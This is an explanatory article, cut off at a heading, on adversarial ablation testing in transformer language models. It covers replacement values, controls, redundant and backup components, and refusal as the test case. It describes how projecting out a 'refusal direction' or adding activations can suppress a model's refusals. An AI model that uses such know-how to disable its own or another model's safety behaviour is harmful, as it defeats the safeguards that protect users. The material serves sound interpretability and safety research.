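# Adversarial ablation tests: does removing a safety component from a language model really remove the behaviour?

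## What an ablation test is, and what the worst-case version adds

In an ablation test, a researcher removes one part of a system, runs the system again and measures what has changed. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits the name to Allen Newell, who borrowed it in 1975 from similar studies in biology. In a language model, the part is a piece of the internal computation, and the researcher removes it by replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the prompt. If the model refuses to help with a crime before the replacement and helps afterwards, that part appears responsible for the refusal.

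That inference can fail. Other parts of the model may be able to do the same job, so the behaviour returns under slightly different conditions. Somebody may also switch the behaviour off without touching the component. An ordinary ablation test can easily miss both problems because it averages over a fixed list of prompts and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In an adversarial ablation test, the tester also searches, within stated limits, for the change to the prompts, internal activity or weights that most undermines the conclusion. The term is descriptive rather than standard, and researchers publish such tests as work on circuit analysis, refusal, unlearning or formal verification.

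### The parts of a transformer, and the behaviour under test

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps in terms that much of the later work on ablation has adopted. Each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score (a logit) for every possible next token.

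Attention heads move information from one token position to another. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds a contribution to the stream. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons work within a single position. Each neuron computes one number from the stream, then adds back a fixed vector scaled by that number. GPT-2 small, an old 124-million-parameter model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. Models have far more neurons than heads. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons in each of their models, which had roughly two to four billion parameters.

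A tester can also remove a direction from the stream. The stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, and a feature such as "this request is harmful" may correspond to a line through that space rather than to its own head or neuron. The dot product of the stream with a unit vector along that line then gives the strength of the feature. Because the stream is a sum, a tester can subtract the contribution of one head or one direction, and later layers will still have a vector to take as input. Those layers may also respond to the change, which causes many of the problems with ablation tests.

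Refusal is the standard safety behaviour in this work. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal is easy to spot because it usually shows in the first few words. Researchers can also measure it with public test sets. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used one called JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful instructions. The chat models refused nearly all of them at first, but many fewer after the researchers removed one direction from the stream.

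### Component and replacement value

Write $a(x)$ for the output of the chosen component on prompt $x$, and $M(x; a)$ for the output of the whole model when the tester sets that component's output to $a$. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use nearly this notation to set out the usual replacement values:

- **Zero ablation:** $M(x; 0)$.
- **Mean ablation:** $M(x; \bar a)$, where $\bar a = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\, a(x')$ is the component's average output over a set of prompts $D$.
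- **Resample ablation:** $M(x; a(x'))$, where $x'$ is another prompt that the tester draws from $D$ at random.

In all of these the replacement is independent of $x$, a property that Li and Janson call total ablation. For a direction with unit vector $\hat v$, the usual operation is a zero ablation of one coordinate of the stream $h$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Later layers could add the direction back, so *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) applies the projection at the input, midpoint and output of every layer.

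The replacement value matters more than it may seem to. Li and Janson separate two effects. Overwriting deletes information about the prompt, which is what the tester wants to study, but it can also insert false or incoherent information, which they call spoofing. A component may never output zero in normal use, and later layers may mishandle a zero when they meet one. A drop in performance mixes both effects. (Their own remedy is a constant that they optimise to do the least damage.)

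Mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to its normal activity. However, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, they delete only the information that varies across the prompts in $D$ and preserve whatever is constant. In a test of refusal, if $D$ contains only harmful requests, every one of them carries the harm signal and so does their mean, so the "ablated" component still signals harm. $D$ therefore needs to include harmless requests too.

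The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five selected heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, by about 41 points, and mean ablation of the same heads lowered it by about 36. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the performance drops under both methods across seven models. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 for five of them but 0.541 for GPT-2, probably because average activations are almost zero in the five models and often are not in GPT-2. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), the choice determined whether the test could distinguish between two groups of heads. Mean ablation lowered a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50 whichever group the researchers removed, so they switched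 to zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive alternative.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) puts all these methods on one scale of dose. A dose of +1 leaves the component's signal unchanged, 0 removes the part that distinguishes one class of prompt from another, and −1 inverts that part. The data determine where zero, mean and resample ablation each fall on the scale, so two testers who both report "an ablation" may have applied quite different doses.

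### Prompts and the measure of behaviour

An ablation result depends on the prompts used in the test. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows how the difference between prompts determines what a test can detect. Swapping in activity from "The Louvre is in" while the model completes "The Colosseum is in" locates the parts that process the landmark, but not the parts that register that the sentence is English, because both sentences are. A test of refusal should therefore compare harmful requests with harmless ones of similar form and length. The tester should also choose the component on one set of prompts and evaluate it on another. Miller and colleagues list six choices in a circuit ablation, including which token positions to ablate and whether to remove the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven published studies they compared used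 the same combination.

Refusal is hard to score. The simplest method searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a reply without one as a successful attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent models harmful requests in languages with little training data. Phrase matching produced a mean attack success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that judged whether the replies were harmful produced 2.7%. Ablation tests are prone to the same error, because nonsense from a damaged model also lacks the stock phrases. Model judges have problems too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack for which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, which reverses the order of the two models.

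One reply per request is also weak evidence. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each unchanged request, the model judge scored at least one reply as harmful for half the requests.

Yes-or-no scores also hide small effects. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on a copying task, which the model solved 99.5% of the time, and on arithmetic, which it never solved. Accuracy can stay near the ceiling despite a large loss of confidence, and it cannot fall below zero. Log-probabilities changed in both cases. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) uses a similar continuous score for refusal, comparing the probability that the reply opens with a typical refusal token (such as "Sorry") with the probability that it opens with anything else. This score is sensitive and takes little compute, but it covers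 only the first token, so it needs a check against full replies.

### Controls

Removing anything at all may hurt a model. Li and Subramani therefore compare each circuit (a set of components that supposedly carries out a task) with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, and define

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy with random set removed} - \text{accuracy with circuit removed}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}$$

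Removing the five selected heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right answer on held-out prompts by an average of 0.412 per head. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the selected heads. The average drop per head was 0.029 for the random sets and 0.051 for the layer-matched sets, and no set reached 0.412.

When the component being tested is a direction, the usual control is a random direction. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction; *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found cosines within about 0.02 of zero in Qwen3-4B. This control is weak for removal tests because activations may barely vary along a random direction, so projecting it out changes them very little. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, also used a fairer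 control, with random directions along which activations vary about as much as along the direction under test. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* adds the removal of a direction that had already failed a validity check. If that also changed behaviour, the procedure would be disturbing the model in some general way.

A component can beat random controls and still be one that the model needs for everything, so the tester also has to measure general ability. The five Llama heads pass this check. Removing them lowered the GSM8K score by about 41 points and general ability by 1 point, while removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points. Many circuits do not pass. Li and Subramani tested circuits found with one common method and saw accuracy on a task fall almost as far when they removed the circuits for other tasks as when they removed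 the task's own; the average difference was 0.7 points. Huang's five heads had a similar weakness. Removing them affected copying more than arithmetic, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.078), and a larger rerun weakened the evidence further (p = 0.274).

The last control checks that the procedure removes the intended component. Huang audited an existing program that was supposed to zero single heads. It instead zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed all the heads together. The resulting ranking of heads was almost uncorrelated with the correct one (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists had no head in common.

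*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) runs this check on Minerva-7B, an Italian and English chat model. The paper takes 116 prompts that the model answered truthfully and removes the direction corresponding to the word for the true answer. The true answer disappeared from 99 of the 116 replies, compared with 3 when a random direction was removed instead. The sentences stayed fluent up to the missing name. For example, the model attributed the Mona Lisa to "an Italian artist named Italian painter". A random direction is an easy control, but general damage to the model is hard to accept as the explanation for such a large difference when the grammar stays intact. The true answer remained in 17 replies, so even a good method misses some cases.

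A stricter check is to look inside the model. Jiang trained probes (simple classifiers that read a quantity off the activations) on small sequence models, removed the direction that a probe used, and then trained a fresh probe on what was left. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 in one model and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another. This can happen if a model stores a value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$. Removing the first coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, so a probe that read the first coordinate fails, but a new one can still read $y$ perfectly from the second. A word can therefore disappear from a model's replies while the information behind it stays in the activations, where a worst-case search can exploit it.

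### Two claims, and the search that attacks each

After a successful ablation, people tend to believe one of two claims about a safety component $A$, neither of which implies the other. The removal claim is that the behaviour is gone without $A$. The protection claim is that the behaviour holds as long as $A$ is intact. An evaluator who has ablated a dangerous behaviour relies on the removal claim, and a developer who guards or monitors a refusal component relies on the protection claim.

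Let $D$ now be a set of harmful prompts, and let $\delta$ stand for some change elsewhere in the system. Write $r_{-A}(x, \delta)$ for the probability that the model refuses prompt $x$ with $A$ removed and the change $\delta$ in place, and $r_{+A}(x, \delta)$ for the same with $A$ intact. The ordinary test measures two averages with no other change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; r_{-A}(x, 0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; r_{+A}(x, 0)$$

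If the first is near 0 and the second near 1, the tester reports that $A$ is responsible for refusal. For the worst-case version the tester must also name a search set $S$ of permitted changes, a cost $c(\delta)$ for each change and a budget $\beta$. The removal claim then faces a maximisation:

$$R = \max_{\delta \in S,\; c(\delta) \le \beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; r_{-A}(x, \delta)$$

The claim holds, relative to $S$ and $\beta$, if $R$ stays near 0. The protection claim faces a minimisation:

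$$P = \min_{\delta \in S,\; c(\delta) \le \beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; r_{+A}(x, \delta)$$

It holds if $P$ stays near 1. With a budget of zero, both expressions reduce to the ordinary averages, and a larger budget can only raise $R$ and lower $P$.

The search set may contain inputs (for example, up to 20 extra tokens), activations (any vector up to a given length, added at one layer) or weights (a given number of steps of further training). The tester can look for one change that works on every prompt, as in the formulas, or for a separate change for each prompt, which makes the attack stronger. The tester can also leave the model as it is and search only for the worst prompt. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) does this by sampling many inputs, measuring how far a circuit's output diverges from the full model's on each, and reporting the maximum and the high percentiles.

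A result means very little without its search set and budget. Given enough budget, both claims are false of every model, because a large enough vector added near the output will force or suppress a refusal whatever the other parts do. A sensible control is to run the same search on a model that never had refusal training. If refusal appears there too, the search has created the behaviour rather than uncovered it. The tester also has to define "intact". Freezing the weights of $A$ still lets its output change when its input changes. Holding its output fixed is a stronger condition and makes the attack harder. A change that breaks a claim disproves it for that search set, but finding no such change doesn't prove the claim, because the search may have been poor.

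The closest established use of these terms is in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which splits the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into small subcomponents. Its training method requires the model's output to stay the same when an adversary partly removes the subcomponents that a given input supposedly does not need, in the most harmful combination. The claim is that the remaining subcomponents protect the model's output in general. In work closer to safety, Yu, Do and colleagues describe removing the refusal direction as an approximation to the worst-case perturbation of a model's safety.

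### A toy model with two parts

Suppose a model has two parts that detect harm. On a harmful request they output $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, and on a harmless one both output 0. The probability of refusal is

$$p = \sigma\big(-3 + 6 \min(1,\, a + b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The minimum means that one working part is enough and a second adds nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda call this structure an OR gate. On harmful requests, zero ablation gives:

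| Parts removed | $a$ | $b$ | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 95.3% |
| A | 0 | 1 | 95.3% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 95.3% |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 4.7% |

Removing both parts lowers the refusal rate from 95.3% to 4.7%, but removing either one alone does not change it at all. A tester who removes parts one at a time may therefore wrongly conclude that neither has anything to do with refusal.

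The replacement value can hide the effect of ablating even both parts together. Suppose half the prompts in $D$ are harmful and half are harmless, so that each part has a mean output of 0.5. Mean ablation of both parts then sets $a + b = 1$ on every prompt. The model still refuses 95.3% of harmful requests, but it now refuses 95.3% of harmless ones as well. A tester who looked only at the harmful prompts would see no effect from removing the entire mechanism.

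If B is instead dormant, then $b = g$ on a harmful request, where $g$ is normally 0 but other activity in the model can raise it. Removing A lowers refusal from 95.3% to 4.7%, so the removal claim for A looks secure. The search set consists of changes to $g$, measured by their size. With A still removed, raising $g$ by 0.5 brings refusal back to 50%, and raising it by 1 brings refusal back to 95.3%.

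The test of the protection claim uses the original model and leaves A intact. If the tester may only remove B, refusal stays at 95.3% and the claim holds. If the tester may instead add a number $s$ to the quantity inside $\sigma$, downstream of both parts, refusal falls to 73.1% with $s = -2$ and to 4.7% with $s = -6$, while $a$ stays at 1.

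## What removing a part can and cannot prove

In the toy model, the effect of removing part A depended entirely on whether B was active. An ablation result therefore depends on both the part removed and what remains in the model, and the tester has to work out which claim about the part it supports.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A set of parts may have any of these properties with respect to a behaviour:

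- **Necessary:** the behaviour fails when the tester removes the set.
- **Sufficient:** the behaviour survives when the tester removes everything else.
- **Complete:** the set leaves out nothing that could carry the behaviour.
- **Specific:** removing the set damages this behaviour much more than it damages others.

Completeness is the hardest to test. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict version in which the tester removes the same parts from the circuit and from the full model. The two must still behave alike, whichever of the circuit's parts are removed. This covers both the sufficiency test (removing none of the parts) and the necessity test (removing all of them), so a strictly complete set passes both. In their own experiments, Chen and colleagues use a looser version that removes the whole circuit and measures the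 damage, which is the same as the necessity test.

Suppose a language model has a part G that processes the request and two parts, A and B, that each detect harm. The model refuses a harmful request if G and at least one detector are working. Every other task also needs G.

| Set | Necessary | Sufficient | Complete | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | yes | no | no | no |
| A and B | yes | no | no | yes |
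| G and A | yes | yes | no | no |
| G, A and B | yes | yes | yes | no |

The set of G and A is the dangerous case because it passes the two usual tests but omits B. The set produces refusals on its own, and removing it stops them, yet B keeps the model refusing if A alone fails. In the earlier toy model, which has no G, part A is sufficient but not necessary. A set can also be specific without being necessary, if removing it makes refusals slightly rarer and affects nothing else.

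### Two rocks and one bottle

Ablation relies on the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Hume sketched in 1748 and David Lewis formalised in 1973. Roughly, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies a standard objection against this theory to neural networks. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. The bottle would still break if only one of them threw, so by this criterion neither throw caused it to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Lewis held that counterfactual dependence is enough for causation but not required for it. A clear effect in an ablation test is therefore evidence that a part matters, but the absence of an effect is very weak evidence that it doesn't.

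In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, and Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Mueller classifies backup heads in language models as a case of preemption. He expects ordinary ablation to reveal the first cause, and the backup to become visible once the first cause is removed. That seems right only if the backup compensates partially. If it compensates fully, removing the first cause leaves the output unchanged, and the tester finds neither.

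Each step in a chain can also depend on the one before it without the last step depending on the first. A hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and lives. He ducked because of the boulder and lived because he ducked, but he would also have lived without the boulder. Similarly, a head may write to a refusal direction that controls refusal, yet removing the head may have no effect on refusal.

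Mueller notes that, as of 2024, researchers had documented preemption in large language models but not simultaneous overdetermination. Parts that push towards the same output often have additive effects, so removing any one of them measurably changes the output. He recommends injecting a part's activity where it is normally absent, as well as removing it where it is present.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

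Chen and colleagues make the case for that advice with three kinds of gate. In their toy transformer, two heads feed one receiver. Each head outputs 1, except that in the ADDER gate the second outputs 1.5. Write $x$ for the sum of the two outputs:

| Gate | Receiver computes | Both heads on | First head removed | Both heads off | First head restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $\max(0, x-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
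| OR | $1-\max(0, 1-x)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | $\max(0, x)$ | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Removing a signal from a working run, which researchers call noising, reveals the heads in the AND and ADDER gates but misses those in the OR gate. Restoring a signal to a corrupted run, or denoising, reveals the heads in the OR and ADDER gates but misses those in the AND gate. Ordinary ablation is noising, so it misses redundant parts. A search that permanently deletes parts as it goes does slightly better. It discards the first OR head it tests and then has to keep the other, so the order of testing determines which head it keeps.

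The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour is a poor guide to which parts to remove to destroy it. That circuit includes only one connection from each OR gate, but the tester must remove every connection in those gates to destroy the behaviour. It also includes every connection in each AND gate, although removing one is enough. The two sets match only at ADDER gates, where both include every connection.

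Chen and colleagues then combined noising and denoising on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing the resulting circuits did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. The connections they labelled OR came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, while AND connections typically joined different functions. This is some evidence for redundancy that Mueller could not yet cite. Their finding that removing a single OR connection has little effect is less informative, because a connection gets the OR label only if noising has missed it.

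Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for the gap between the two measurements. Let $Y_{11}$ be the output with both the part and the rest of the model in their normal state. A 0 in the first place means that the part is corrupted, and a 0 in the second place means that the rest is. Then

$$\underbrace{(Y_{11}-Y_{01})}_{\text{removing}} - \underbrace{(Y_{10}-Y_{00})}_{\text{restoring}} = Y_{11}-Y_{01}-Y_{10}+Y_{00}$$

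The right-hand side is the interaction between the part and everything else. For the gates in the table, it is +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for ADDER.

In real models, the interaction can be large enough to change how the parts rank. In indirect object identification (IOI), a standard task, a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On this task, the ranking of heads in GPT-2 medium by removal had a correlation of only 0.15 with the ranking by restoration. The correlation reached 0.996 on a grammar task whose paired prompts differ in a single word, because the interaction shrinks as the two prompts become more alike. A method that works on artificial test models may still fail on real ones. Of 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, 99 showed no interaction, which makes them an unusually easy test.

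### A dormant backup can look like an irrelevant part

Perhaps a tester could avoid removing parts in combination by measuring each one more carefully. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that this can fail. Their counterexample has a main part, a backup with activity $b$, and an irrelevant part with activity $n$. Its output scores are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,b\,\big]\,w$$

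where $w$ is the contribution that produces the behaviour, and $q$ is 1 while the main part works and 0 after its removal. The irrelevant part does not appear in the formula. Both $b$ and $n$ equal 1 on the prompt in question.

In the intact model $q = 1$, so the bracket equals 1 whatever $b$ is. The backup $b$ and the irrelevant part $n$ have the same activity. The derivative of the output with respect to $b$ is $(1-q)w = 0$, and the derivative with respect to $n$ is also 0. Removing either part leaves the output unchanged. Any score that uses only these three measurements must therefore give both parts the same value.

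After the main part is removed, $q = 0$ and the backup supplies all of $w$, so the output doesn't change. Removing the backup too deletes $w$, while removing the irrelevant part still has no effect.

The proof shows that such a case can exist, not that it is common, and it covers only measurements of one part at a time. Anyone who could read the formula would see $b$ in it, but a large language model's computation is rarely that easy to read. Real backups tend to be easier to detect, and in Gong and colleagues' experiments the best intact-model scores ranked the known backups in GPT-2 small somewhat better than chance. Even so, scanning every part of the intact model and finding no backup does not establish that removing the main part removes the behaviour. The tester has to take out the main part and scan again.

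### Splitting a joint effect into interactions

Gong and colleagues also work out what the second scan measures. Let $\delta_M$ be the drop in the output when the tester removes a set of parts $M$, with $\delta_\emptyset = 0$. For each set $T$, define the interaction

$$I_T = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\, \delta_A$$

For a single part this is just its own effect, $I_{\{u\}} = \delta_u$. For a pair it is the damage beyond the sum of the separate effects, $I_{\{u,v\}} = \delta_{\{u,v\}} - \delta_u - \delta_v$. Adding up the interactions of all the subsets of $M$ recovers the joint effect exactly:

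$$\delta_M = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq M} I_T$$

This follows from substituting the definition. Each $\delta_A$ then occurs once for every $T$ that contains $A$ and lies within $M$. If $M$ has $k$ more parts than $A$, there are $\binom{k}{j}$ such sets with $j$ parts beyond those in $A$, each with sign $(-1)^j$. The signs sum to $(1-1)^k$, which is 0 unless $k = 0$, so only $\delta_M$ remains.

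Now suppose the tester has already removed a set $S$ and then removes one more part $u$. The additional damage is

$$\delta_{S \cup \{u\}} - \delta_S = I_{\{u\}} + \sum_{s \in S} I_{\{u,s\}} + \dots$$

since every term without $u$ cancels. A single extra measurement therefore captures the total of all the interactions between $u$ and the missing parts, though it cannot separate them.

The toy model with two harm detectors gives the simplest case. The quantity inside $\sigma$, which is the log-odds of refusal, is $-3 + 6\min(1, a+b)$. For comparison, take a second model in which the log-odds are $3a + 3b$, so that the detectors simply add up:

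| Model and measure | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant detectors, log-odds | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Additive detectors, log-odds | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Additive detectors, refusal rate in points | 4.5 | 4.5 | 49.8 | 40.8 |

The bottom two rows describe the same model, which refuses 99.8% of harmful requests with both detectors, 95.3% with one and 50% with neither. Each detector adds the same amount to the log-odds of refusal whether or not the other is present, so neither acts as a backup. The refusal rates can suggest a backup because the rate starts near 100%, and removing one detector lowers it only slightly. A large interaction in refusal rates is therefore weak evidence of a backup unless it also appears in the log-odds.

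Interactions in real models can be large. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed the three main name-moving heads for IOI together with eight known backups, and the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. Interactions can also make a larger removal less harmful than a smaller one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit hurt the model more than removing all 144 heads.

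Measuring every combination of attention heads is impractical because 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets in total.

### How small is a minimal circuit?

Researchers usually reduce a circuit by deleting parts until no further deletion is possible. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how little this may guarantee. They use a network of six parts whose outputs combine by XOR (written $\oplus$), an operation in which two equal terms cancel:

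$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0$$

The whole network outputs $x_2$, and a circuit counts as faithful if it does the same on every input. There are four grades of minimality, from weak to strong:

- **Quasi-minimal:** at least one part is indispensable. All six parts together qualify, since $v_1$ cannot go, although $v_6$ can.
- **Locally minimal:** no single part can go. An example is $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$.
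- **Subset-minimal:** no combination of parts can go. An example is $\{v_2, v_4\}$.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no faithful circuit has fewer parts. Here that is $\{v_1\}$.

(Hadad and colleagues give $v_1$ to $v_5$ as their example of quasi-minimality. That set is in fact locally minimal already, because losing any one of the five changes the output.)

The set $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ looks minimal if parts are deleted one at a time, but $v_2$ and $v_3$ can be deleted together because they cancel. Similarly, if a network computes $\max(0,x) - \max(0,x) + x$ in three parts, deleting any one of them changes the output for positive $x$, but deleting the first two together does not. The circuits $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ also have no part in common, so finding a subset-minimal circuit does not show that it is the only explanation.

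This problem does not arise if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. One pass of single deletions then always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. If the result contained a smaller faithful circuit, it would also contain a part that the smaller circuit lacks. When the search tested that part, the remaining parts still included the whole smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they were faithful and the search would have deleted the part.

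The XOR network is not monotonic, since $\{v_1\}$ is faithful but $\{v_1, v_2\}$ is not. The IOI result with 26 and 144 heads suggests that ordinary ablation of language models is not monotonic either.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a worst-case test can restore the property that adding parts to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The circuit must work for every replacement value in a continuous range. That range must include the values that the parts take on the inputs under test and every combination of values across parts. A part outside the circuit may then take any value in the range, including its correct one. Moving the part into the circuit fixes it at the correct value, which leaves only cases that the circuit has already passed.

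### Blocking sets and the cost of finding them

Assuming monotonicity, Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a set of parts whose removal makes the full model unfaithful. If the behaviour is refusal, removing a blocking set stops it. In the example with G, A and B, the circuits that can produce refusal are {G, A}, {G, B} and {G, A, B}. The minimal blocking sets, from which no part can be left out, are {G} and {A, B}.

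The working circuits determine the blocking sets, and vice versa. A blocking set must contain at least one part of every working circuit, because any circuit left intact would still produce the behaviour. Likewise, a working circuit must contain at least one part of every blocking set. The smallest blocking set is therefore the smallest set that shares a part with every circuit, which is {G} in this example. The smallest circuit is the smallest set that shares a part with every blocking set, which is either {G, A} or {G, B}.

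Computer scientists call this the minimum hitting set problem, which is to find the fewest elements that include at least one from each set in a collection. Deciding whether a hitting set of a given size exists is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently, though modern solvers often work well in practice. Compiling the collection is harder, because the tester has to run the model with each candidate set removed.

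Hadad and colleagues test all single parts, then pairs, then triples, and compute a hitting set for the blocking sets found so far. This gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, and the bound becomes exact if the search runs to the end. In their experiments on small image classifiers, they stopped at triples. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, also testing sets of four would add about 17 million sets. A search that stops at triples cannot find a refusal mechanism with four interchangeable parts, so none of the four would appear to matter.

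### Does the circuit belong to the task?

Even a circuit that is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour may be one that the model uses for everything. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six published circuits against three strict criteria: the circuit should perform as well as the full model, the model's performance without the circuit should be statistically independent of the full model's performance, and the circuit should have no superfluous connections.

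Two circuits from compiled models passed all three tests. Of the four circuits from trained models, one for continuing repeated sequences passed the tests for independence and superfluous connections, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the test for superfluous connections. The IOI circuit and a circuit for comparing years failed all three. About half the connections in the year circuit could be removed without any loss of faithfulness.

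The independence test is the most direct test of the removal claim. Three of the four circuits from trained models failed it, so some information about the task remained after they were removed. A pass is less conclusive than a failure, because a circuit passes whenever the test detects no dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses dependence that is there.

Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from elsewhere in the model. But for IOI and the year task, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when the replacement values came from altered prompts but not under zero ablation, so the size of the damage depended partly on the replacement method.

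Random sets cannot settle specificity, which is why Li and Subramani also compared circuits for different tasks. The 0.7-point difference mentioned earlier is one of four averages from that comparison, which covered six tasks and five models. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss of accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, their specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

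They built circuits from whole components (heads and MLP blocks) or from single neurons, and estimated importance with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP. They also measured reuse, the share of the circuit for a single prompt that belongs to the circuit for the task as a whole:

| Circuit units | Method | Specificity gap (points) | Median reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% |
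| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 4.5% |

Circuits made of whole components recur from prompt to prompt but are barely specific to their task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, which probably do general work that any task requires. Circuits made of individual neurons are more task-specific, but they change with almost every prompt.

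There were exceptions in both directions. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI left IOI accuracy unchanged. The circuits also depended heavily on the method used to find them. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped less (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks (0.56).

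None of the six tasks was refusal, and Li and Subramani think their results apply less directly to safety interventions that change a direction in the activations. A direction can span many heads and neurons, so its specificity has to be measured separately.

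## Experiments in which other parts make up for the one removed

Researchers discovered real backups by accident, while checking a circuit they thought was complete. They now use the term self-repair for the general effect, in which later parts of the model change what they contribute after an ablation and some of the lost behaviour returns.

### Name completion and its backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small performs IOI, the name-completion task in which the right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

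The circuit contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, and others carry that information to the end of the sentence. There it steers a last group of heads, the name movers, away from "John", so they attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

There seemed to be three name movers. To check for others, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, using mean ablation over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched again for heads that write directly to the output and found eight more, which they called backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

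The same paper includes an early worst-case search to test the strict form of completeness. The circuit and the full model behaved alike when Wang and colleagues removed the same random heads, or the same whole groups of heads, from both. But a greedy search, which chose heads one by one to widen the gap between the two, found sets whose removal left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the full model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

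Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step. A model trained this way performs better if other parts can take over from those switched off.

### The Hydra effect

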